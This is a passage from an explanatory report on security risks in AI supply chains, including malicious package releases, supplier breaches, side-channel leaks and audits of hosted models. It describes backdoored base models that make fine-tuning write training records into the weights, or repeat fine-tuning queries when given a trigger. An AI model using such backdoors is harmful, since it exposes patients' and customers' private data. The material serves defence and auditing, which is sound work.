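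Many flagged models are probably harmless, so these numbers do not measure attacks. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned descendants was YOLO11, which detects objects in images. Qin and colleagues judged its file benign, although all three older scanners flagged it. The model mentioned most often in the GitHub code was a dummy that Hugging Face uses for testing.

Nguyen and colleagues' findings about developers' habits are more worrying, and they don't depend on whether the flags were right. In 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, none of the recurring patterns of code checked the model's hash or provenance. The researchers also found 533 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that the model's reported loading flaw could affect. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard, and the other 272 used loading functions that had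 none. Separately, 48 pieces of code explicitly allowed Python files from the model's repository to run.

Inspecting model files also does not detect tampering with the software that opens them. The 2024 cryptocurrency miner was hidden in the Ultralytics library, which people use to run YOLO models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the attackers altered the parts of the library that download and load models, so the miner could run even if the model file was clean.

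### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The October attack on LiteLLM's users was the second that year. The first probably began with Trivy, a free security tool that scans software for known flaws. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that a group known as TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. Developers often run such scanners automatically in their build systems, where the scanners may be able to read the passwords and keys that a project uses for testing and publishing. The LiteLLM job that installed Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including those for publishing on PyPI, Python's public package index.

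LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy (*Security Update*, 2026), but nobody has proved it. Boost Security examined a sample of that job's runs between 19 and 24 March and found that all of them had installed a clean version of Trivy. The company's working theory is that a developer or some other automated job fetched the malicious version from elsewhere. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), a notice sent to a security mailing list the day after the attack, says only that Trivy was "apparently" the route.

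The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They used stolen publishing credentials and bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway, while the code in 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, as in the October release.

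The group also controlled the GitHub account of one of LiteLLM's maintainers. A researcher posted a public warning at 11:48, and about an hour later the attackers used that account to close it. Other accounts, many apparently stolen from real developers, filled the thread with meaningless thanks, which made up 293 of its 334 comments. Starting shortly before 13:00, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several had names that identified them as customers' production systems.

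Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's advisory gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which would mean about 11:19. In Boost Security's timeline, the packages were still available at 12:49, when the attackers closed the warning, and another account puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) repeats the figure of 40 minutes and adds that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded it from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected, and a deployer checking its records should use this longer period.

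Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, was among the customers affected. According to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. An AI system wrote that summary, so the figures need some caution. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components and did not pick up the new releases. Anyone who requested the latest version from PyPI during those hours could have received the malicious one.

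LiteLLM then replaced its credentials and audited its releases back to version 1.78.0, comparing each published package with the source code it should have come from. On 30 March it announced a clean version from a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. It also began signing its container images.

Attackers later targeted other AI software. In May, a campaign that hit more than 170 JavaScript packages also put a malicious version of Mistral's Python package on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its gateway was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the package.

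### How signing works

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since its publisher signed it. The publisher first puts each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If one bit of the file changes, the number will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A large model usually consists of many files, so the publisher lists their names and hashes in a manifest, M. The publisher then hashes the manifest and signs the result with a secret key:

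s = Sign(secret key, H(M))

The user downloads the files, the manifest and the signature s, hashes every file again, and compares the results with the manifest. The user also checks the signature with the publisher's public key:

Verify(public key, H(M), s) = true

If either check fails, the user should not load the model. The checks have to come before loading because malicious code in a pickle file could take control of the computer and falsify any later result.

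The user also needs the right public key. An intruder who can replace both the files and the advertised key can sign the altered files with their own key. LiteLLM therefore recommends fetching its key from a fixed version of its code repository. A hash posted next to a download is weaker than a signature, since anyone who can change that page can replace both the hash and the file.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool signs all of a model's files together. It can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the publisher's account and records the signature in a public log. Publishers can search the log for signatures in their name that they did not make.

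Meiklejohn and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in the position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the argument as being that models have a supply-chain problem like that of software packages, which signing and provenance records can help to solve. An attacker might replace a published model with malware, or a developer might train one with a flawed library or on poisoned data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers use Sigstore to sign models and to prove facts about their training data.

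Signing is a good defence against the replacement of a model, because it protects users even if the model hub is compromised. Intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation found that they had not altered public models, but users could not easily check this themselves without a signature from the publisher.

Signing is less effective against poisoning. A signed record can identify the dataset a developer used, but it would not reveal whether the dataset contained a few hundred poisoned documents.

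After fine-tuning, the original developer's signature no longer matches the model's weights. The hospital's contractor would have to check the base model's signature, fine-tune the model, and sign the result. The hospital can then verify that it received the contractor's files, but it needs another kind of record to know which model the contractor started from.

### Build provenance and bills of materials

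Build provenance is a record of how a file was built. It identifies the file by its hash and lists the build system, source code and settings used. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open standard that grades this evidence. Build level 1 requires a provenance record, but it may be incomplete or unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps.

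For a trained model, the equivalent record would name the base model, the datasets and the training code. This record is harder to check independently than one for ordinary software. Rebuilding a program from the same source code with the same tools can often reproduce it exactly, but repeating a long training run is expensive and may give slightly different weights.

Provenance would have helped in March if LiteLLM had already published it and customers had required it. The attackers uploaded their packages outside the official pipeline, and stolen PyPI credentials alone would not have let them produce a provenance record from that pipeline. After the attack, LiteLLM said it planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release was genuine.

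An AI bill of materials lists the components of the whole system. SPDX 3, a standard from the Linux Foundation, has sections for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, also covers machine-learning components. Either can list a model's version, base model, training data and software in a form that programs can search. Some security frameworks now call for suppliers to provide such a list.

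If the hospital had a bill of materials for its letter-writing system, it could find out within minutes whether the system used LiteLLM 1.82.7. Without one, someone would have to search each server and ask the contractor and the inference provider to do the same. However, the supplier writes the bill of materials, and a signature on it does not prove that it is complete.

Adoption in 2026 is uneven. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue, and LiteLLM signs its container images, but a signature has no effect unless someone checks it. Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that developers routinely do so. They describe AI bills of materials as still at an early stage for recording security and provenance. They also found nothing for models as mature as the tools for ordinary software, which include files that fix the expected hash of every component and programs that warn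 developers about vulnerable packages. They argue for combining bills of materials with machine-readable records of known flaws, so that a warning about one model also covers the models fine-tuned from it.

### A valid signature on malicious software

After March, LiteLLM strengthened its release process and introduced signing, but neither measure stopped the October attack. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that intruders used stolen GitHub credentials to both submit and approve the release. A customer who verified a signed image would have correctly confirmed that it came from LiteLLM's release system.

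LiteLLM's rule that two people must take part in a release also failed. Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a device in the company's office had to approve it. That week, to allow more frequent releases, LiteLLM had let any two engineers make a release, and the intruders had stolen credentials from more than one person. They also had the credentials of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which Wang notes would have let them remove the restriction themselves.

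Build provenance might have exposed the October release, because the intruders had made the pipeline take the package from a different repository. A customer would have had to obtain a record naming that repository and compare it with the expected one. However, intruders with the owner's access could have passed this check by putting their code in the genuine repository.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and in November it moved to signing without a stored key, so there is no longer a key for an intruder to steal and use elsewhere. However, an intruder who controls the pipeline can still make it sign a malicious release.

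Even when nobody has stolen anything, a publisher can put a valid signature on something harmful, such as the backdoored loan model. Rahaman, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *(A)iSpy* that signing can authenticate an add-on a user installed to speed up training and inference, but doesn't show what the add-on does to the model's data while it runs.

A deployer can reduce its exposure to bad releases by waiting a few days before installing each update. People discovered both LiteLLM attacks within hours, so a customer that waited this long would have avoided both. The delay would leave known flaws open for longer, so urgent security fixes need a faster route. The hospital can limit the damage from a bad release that it does install by running the gateway on a separate machine that holds only the credentials the gateway needs.

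## How does data given to an AI supplier get exposed?

A hospital that uses an inference provider has to send it patients' notes, even if all the software the hospital installs is genuine and harmless. Encryption protects the notes in transit, but the provider has to decrypt them before an ordinary model can process them. Their confidentiality then depends on how many copies the provider and its suppliers make, how long they keep those copies, and who can access them.

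### Where copies of a prompt arise

Suppose a doctor asks the letter-writing assistant for a referral to a heart specialist. The first copy of the request may be made inside the hospital, because many gateways can log requests and replies to help staff trace faults and costs. The hospital controls this log, but people can easily forget it when listing what a supplier might lose.

At the provider, a server checks the hospital's key, decrypts the request and queues it for a processor. The model reads the request and generates the draft in the processor's memory. The provider may then keep some intermediate calculations for a few minutes in a prompt cache, which saves work if another request begins with the same text. Logs last longer than these short-lived copies, and an engineer's record of an error may include the request that caused it.

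Abuse review creates more copies of customers' data. Many providers run automatic filters over prompts to detect misuse, keep recent traffic in case they need to investigate, and let staff or contractors read what the filters flag. In 2025, OpenAI usually kept such logs for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation, and Anthropic said it might keep flagged conversations for up to two years. A filter could flag a doctor's letter about an overdose or an assault even though the doctor had done nothing wrong.

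Customers make some of the longest-lived copies. The hospital might upload an evaluation set of a few hundred real requests and good answers to compare two models, and its contractor uploads thousands of old letters to fine-tune one. These files usually stay until someone deletes them, and backups may last longer. The provider may also use subcontractors for storage, error tracking or scoring answers, and each adds more staff, as well as credentials that an intruder could steal.

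### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to write prompts and answers to lasting storage once it has replied. It normally covers live requests to particular services, but not files the customer uploads, conversations the customer asks the provider to remember, fine-tuned weights, stored keys or billing records. It also does not cover the hospital's own gateway, or an outside search tool that the model uses while writing an answer. Some providers also make exceptions for legal demands and suspected abuse.

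The breaches at Fireworks show how much a zero-retention promise does not cover. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks applied zero retention by default to its inference service, its training toolkit and a product called Nexus, and had no evidence that anyone had taken prompts or answers from them. The intruders still obtained secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers.

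A provider's promise of zero retention is still worth having. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their conversations. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days before deleting them, an intruder could steal them or a court could demand them during that time.

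Customers cannot check a provider's promise not to keep their data, because the answers look the same whether or not the provider keeps a copy. Whatever the provider's storage policy, an intruder on the running servers could record requests as they arrive, unless encryption or protected hardware prevents the intruder from reading them.

### The two breaches at Fireworks

The breach that Fireworks discovered on 6 October involved misuse of its internal credentials. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got them. According to David, the credentials gave access to the environment variables of customers' evaluation jobs. Environment variables are named settings that a program reads while it runs. An evaluation job runs a model on test questions and scores the answers, and it may need keys to fetch data or call other services. A supplier can encrypt a customer's key in storage, but it usually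 has to give the key to the job in readable form.

In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. A month later, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruders had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. A customer that had relied on the October notice would have replaced its keys but not moved its datasets.

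The second breach came through Fireworks's cloud host and began with a security incident there on 23 October. The next day an intruder ran an unauthorised program on Fireworks's development machines, which exposed more customer data. Bloomberg's account, published by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), cites an unnamed person who put the number of files at tens of thousands, some containing customer data. Press accounts differ on which breach led to the loss of the datasets and weights. Bloomberg attributes it to the first, while 杨 attributes the wider loss to the second.

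Fireworks linked the attacks to a criminal group that profits from "LLMjacking", the theft and resale of access to language models. The victim gets the bill for the buyers' use. Greig reports that Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some organisations, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. Such thieves mainly want keys, and an inference provider holds keys for thousands of companies.

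Fireworks replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened its network security. It also temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch jobs and training, which some customers had been using. According to 杨, Fireworks had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

### How the breaches reached Uber, Cursor and Notion

Uber, Cursor and Notion all disclosed losses that followed the misuse of Fireworks's credentials. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The data was also held in different places, so the same precaution would not have protected every customer.

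Uber's data was in cloud storage that Uber had created for the supplier's work. Uber's filing with Iowa's attorney general dates the intrusion to 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse (Lilly, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, 2026). The intruder took images of driving licences, and names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Early counts reached only 7,870 people, the sum of the notices in Rhode Island, Massachusetts and South Carolina listed in EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026). Later filings put the national total at 149,346.

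The stolen credentials were valid and set off no alert, so Uber learned of the theft only when the supplier told it on 9 October (CyberSec24, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records*, 2026). Uber then cut the connection. The credentials gave no access to other Uber systems, which limited the loss to one data store. An alarm for unusual downloads, or a rule that accepted the supplier's credentials only from the supplier's own network, might have caught or stopped the intruder sooner.

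Cursor also kept the exposed data in its own storage. Fireworks's key opened a read-only store of agent traces, which are records of what a coding agent read, wrote and ran. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the intruder copied traces from the store, most of them from 2025. The copied traces came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on that data.

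Some of the unredacted credentials in the traces evidently still worked. The intruder used them to get into online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found archived source code, customer support data, emails and more credentials. One of those credentials gave access to the cache from which Cursor serves extensions, the add-ons that users install in the editor. On 29 October the intruder placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache. The key was read-only, but the data it opened contained other keys that allowed writing.

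The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users could have received it. Cursor's *Security notice* describes code that sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to open a lasting remote connection. On most machines the connection would have failed because it needed administrator rights that the editor normally lacks. The extension still added the attacker's login key and background scripts, so removing the extension was not enough to clean the machine. Anthropic's own release was unaffected, and Microsoft found no malicious copy in its separate marketplace (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

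Cursor said that less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed and less than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, but most of the harm came from the access that a handful of credentials gave. Cursor later moved all its inference away from Fireworks, replaced every credential in its internal systems and extended its scanning for secrets left in stored data. It also shut down some services as a precaution, which interrupted features for customers whose data nobody had accessed.

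Notion's data was in Fireworks's systems because Notion used Fireworks both to answer live requests with open-weight models and to sort users' chats into categories for a feature called Insights. The stolen transcripts were the ones used for Insights. The same text could therefore pass through the live service, which kept nothing, and then be stored in a file for Insights.

The timeline in Notion (2026) shows how slowly a customer may learn what it has lost. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning. On 4 November it deleted its data from Fireworks, which could prevent another theft but could not recover data already taken. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have taken customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset.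 Notion told the affected customers on 9 November.

Transcripts are less useful to a thief when they don't name the writer or workspace, but people sometimes type names, passwords and business plans into a chat. Notion advised affected customers to treat the contents as exposed and replace any credentials they had pasted in.

A supplier that doesn't run a model can also expose data about an AI company's customers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used its website for developers. In November 2025 an attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel, which discovered the attack on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers among the data that may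 have leaked, but no prompts, passwords or keys. This loss was milder than Cursor's, but criminals can use the names and email addresses of a service's known users to write convincing fraudulent emails.

### Leaks through timing and encrypted traffic

Stolen keys caused all of these incidents for which the companies have disclosed a cause. Researchers have also measured leaks in which the attacker only observes how a service behaves.

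A prompt cache can leak data when customers share it. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes numbers for each token that it uses to process later tokens. If two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can reuse those numbers, and the first word of the second answer arrives sooner. An attacker can therefore submit a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

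In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested whether providers share cached prompts between customers. They sent prompts from one account, repeated them from another, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. Of 17 providers, they found caching at eight and sharing between customers at seven, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers told them about the findings. Giving each customer a separate cache stops customers from probing one another's prompts this way, though colleagues who share an account may still be able to do so.

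The attack is difficult because, to learn something about a patient, the attacker would have to guess the exact opening of the hospital's prompt, including its standing instructions. Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker can't reliably test the same text again until the entry expires. Short, predictable prompts are at more risk than long, varied ones.

Another leak comes from streaming, in which a service sends an answer word by word as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but usually not the size of each packet. If every packet carries one token, anyone watching the connection can work out the sequence of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to infer the text from these lengths. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. Services can respond by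 adding random padding or sending several tokens at once.

The sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model, even when tokens are sent in groups. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to detect one sensitive topic, money laundering, using the encrypted traffic of 28 language models. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic, the classifiers for many of the models found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. That would be enough for an internet provider or a government to identify some of the people discussing the topic without reading their messages. Padding, grouping tokens and inserting dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

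The hospital's simplest defence is to turn off streaming and receive each draft whole once it is finished. The doctor waits longer for the first word, but an observer can no longer see most of the pattern, although they may still see the total length of the letter.

### Failures of separation between customers

Inference providers keep prices down by running many customers' work on the same machines. Software has to keep those customers' data separate, and ordinary bugs can make it fail. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) found that the same bug may have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Requests and replies had become mismatched on shared connections, so one user's data went to another without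 anyone attacking the service.

Deliberate attacks may start with an uploaded model. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face, whose servers ran it like any customer's model. The researchers then used weaknesses in the shared system to gain access that could have exposed other customers' data. They found a similar flaw at Replicate, another model host, that could have let an attacker read and alter other customers' prompts and results. Both companies fixed the faults, and neither case involved known theft. A provider that accepts models from its customers has to treat every model as a potentially malicious program.

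Data can also leak between programs that share a processor. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some graphics processors did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. An attacker who could run a program on the same processor could therefore read what the victim's program had left there. On one AMD processor running a model with 7 billion weights, about 181 megabytes leaked for each query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy. The flaw affected some chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not the Nvidia chips tested. A hospital can reduce this risk, and several others in shared hosting, by paying for machines that serve no other customer.

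### Models altered to reveal fine-tuning data

When the hospital's contractor fine-tunes an open-weight model on the letters, the model's developer never sees them. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a dishonest developer might still recover some of the letters by preparing the model so that fine-tuning writes them into its weights.

The method uses the ordinary arithmetic of training. A common kind of artificial neuron takes an input vector x and outputs max(0, w·x + b), where w and b are weights. If g is the rate at which the model's error changes with the neuron's output, and η is the size of the training step, then one example that activates the neuron changes its weights by

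Δw = −ηg x and Δb = −ηg.

Dividing the first change by the second gives Δw/Δb = x, the input itself. The attacker knows the original weights, so they can compute both changes once they have the fine-tuned weights. Normally, thousands of examples activate each neuron, and their effects on its weights mix together. Feng and Tramèr set the weights so that a neuron responds to very few examples and the first training step that updates it also switches it off. Later training then leaves the captured example intact. They also set the earlier layers to pass the original input through to these neurons.

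The attack is easiest if the attacker obtains the fine-tuned weights, for example because the contractor publishes them or an intruder copies them from a host. Later work needed only the ability to send questions to the finished model. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models to repeat the queries from any later fine-tuning when given a special instruction. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word in realistic settings, and up to 94.9% in more favourable ones. A defence based on detecting the altered behaviour failed against an improved version of the attack.

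In the hospital's case, the queries would be the clinical notes from which the doctors wrote their letters. The best protection is to remove names and other identifying details before the contractor sees the notes, because a model cannot reveal details it never received. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the effect of any one record, also helps. But many developers choose loose settings for it because they assume real attacks fall well short of the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr found that these settings are unsafe when the base model comes from someone dishonest.

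### Theft and copying of the supplier's weights

Suppliers can also have their own models exposed by the organisations they deal with. A developer that lets another company host its private model gives that company the weights and, like the hospital, depends on its supplier's security. The incomplete models taken from Fireworks belonged to its customers, who may have spent heavily on training and data collection. A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying, remove its restrictions and search it privately for flaws. The owner can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, but has no similar way to disable stolen weights.

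An attacker can sometimes work out weights from a model's answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave a simple case in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, gives a probability p that satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

If the service returns exact probabilities, each query gives one linear equation in the model's unknown weights. A medical risk score with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. Recovering the model takes much longer if the service returns only "high risk" or "low risk".

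Nobody can solve for a whole large language model in this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last step of such a model multiplies an internal vector h, with a few thousand numbers, by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary, z = Wh. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only as many independent directions as h has numbers. By collecting enough lists, the researchers could count those directions and recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models, whose internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that it would cost less than $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder. The attack did not recover the other layers, which hold most of what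 a model has learned.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which copies the strong model's abilities but not its weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It is common across the industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. A US official called it the main reason China is catching up, while people familiar with the Chinese developers regarded it as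 one of several reasons.

The dispute affects customers who have no interest in copying a model. To detect distillation, a provider has to look for patterns in queries, often across many accounts and over a long period. This gives the provider a reason to keep records that a customer such as a hospital would want deleted.

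## How can a customer tell which model is answering?

A hospital that pays for a named model gets back only text, which another model could have written. The reply usually includes the model's name, but the service fills in that field itself. Asking the model is also unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from other developers a standing instruction that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally repeated the claim. Checking a service requires comparing its answers with those from a source the customer trusts.

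### Why a hosted model may differ from the one named

A provider can save money by running a smaller model under a larger one's name. It might also send requests to another model when the requested one is busy. A less obvious way to save money is quantisation, which stores the model's weights in a less precise number format. Using 8 bits per weight instead of 16 halves the memory the weights need and usually changes the answers only slightly. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

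A service can also give wrong answers when it is running the right weights. Many services put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's text, and changing them can affect every reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X under a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Providers also update models without telling customers and make mistakes in the software that runs the models.

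Mistakes in configuring or serving a model can look like cheating by the provider. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, kept hearing from users whose benchmark scores were too low. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these users had the wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Moonshot then compared other companies' Kimi services with its own and found widespread differences. Some errors come from the serving software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces Kimi K2's failures in using tools to the template that formats conversations for the model, and updated templates fixed them.

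The hospital would get worse letters in either case, so it needs a test that detects both. The cause matters once the test has found a problem, because an honest provider will correct its settings but a dishonest one may try to evade the next test.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose words partly at random, so an honest service gives different answers to the same question. Even when Cai and colleagues turned this randomness off for 100 prompts, the hosts' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. A useful test therefore compares patterns across many answers.

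The tester first collects answers from the reference model, then sends the same prompts with the same settings to the service. The tester then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers and works out how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large if both sets came from the same model.

Suppose the hospital asks each source 50 times to pick red, blue or green. Even in such a trivial choice, a model tends to pick some answers more often than others, and these tendencies differ between models.

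| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Hosted service | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Expected from each if they are the same | 24 | 17.5 | 8.5 |

One common distance is the chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all six counts:

χ² = 2 × (6²/24 + 2.5²/17.5 + 3.5²/8.5) ≈ 6.6

To see how often a distance this large would arise by chance, the hospital can pool all 100 answers, shuffle them, deal them into two sets of 50 and calculate the distance again. If it repeats this many times, about 4% of the shuffles will give a distance of 6.6 or more, so this service would fail a test with a 5% threshold but pass one with a 1% threshold. If the same proportions held for 100 answers from each source, the distance would double to 13.2, and a distance at least that large would arise by chance only about once in 700 shuffles.

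The threshold is also the false-alarm rate. A hospital that tested an honest service every day at a 5% threshold would get about 18 false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before accusing the provider.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five questions of this kind and collected 50 answers to each. They tried 16 models in all 240 combinations of claimed and actual model. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off cost of less than a dollar to collect the reference answers. However, a change in settings alone could make an honest service fail the test.

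A provider is harder to catch if it uses the substitute model for only some requests. If the counts in the table reflect the two models' true answer frequencies and a fifth of requests go to the substitute, the share of red answers would fall from 60% to about 55%, instead of to 36%. Because every difference is a fifth as large, the hospital would need roughly 25 times as many answers to be equally confident.

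### Audits of model hosts

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this approach to longer text, such as continuations of Wikipedia passages. The test compares two answers position by position and counts the matching characters. If answers from the same source match much more often than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints, through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had published. The false-alarm rate was set at 1%, so chance would explain fewer than one of the eleven. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints were as far from the published weights as a different model would have been. The test could not identify the cause, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that change a model's answers. Together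 AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of the company.

Cai and colleagues then tried the same test against a provider that cheats on only some answers. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model, the test did no better than chance. With smaller models, it usually failed to detect the 8-bit version even when every answer came from it.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares hosts of the company's Kimi model by sending each the same prompts and checking when the model calls a tool and whether the call has the right form. In the November 2025 results, the model made 1,958 valid calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 at Fireworks. Every call at Fireworks had the right form, so a check of form alone would have missed the difference. Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi, but it has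 published most of the test so that others can repeat it. The newer version adds checks on images, long answers and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

### Audits of resellers

Resellers offer access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries the developers do not serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 academic papers relied on 17 resellers whose sources are undocumented. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers by matching answers to patterns typical of known models. Eleven (46%) failed the test. One of them, sold as GPT-5 at the official price, most resembled an open-weight model with only 9 billion weights.

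In a trial where Zhang and colleagues knew which model was running, their method raised false alarms on 3% of checks and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao's test had a similar false-alarm rate but missed 19%. The trial covered only three honest set-ups and three substitutions, so error rates in the market could be quite different.

The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on questions from a US medical licensing exam was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering, but they could not confirm it. For a hospital, testing a model on the kind of work the hospital does is at least as important as checking which model it is.

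In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 25 factual and reasoning questions five times each and compared the scores with those from the official services. The test flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the study does not establish that more expensive resellers are more faithful. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy.

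Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Six resellers failed both times, three failed only the first time, and two failed only the second. Some of these changes involved small differences near the threshold, but one reseller's GPT-6 Astra went from matching the official score to scoring 25 percentage points below it, a change that a single test before signing a contract would have missed.

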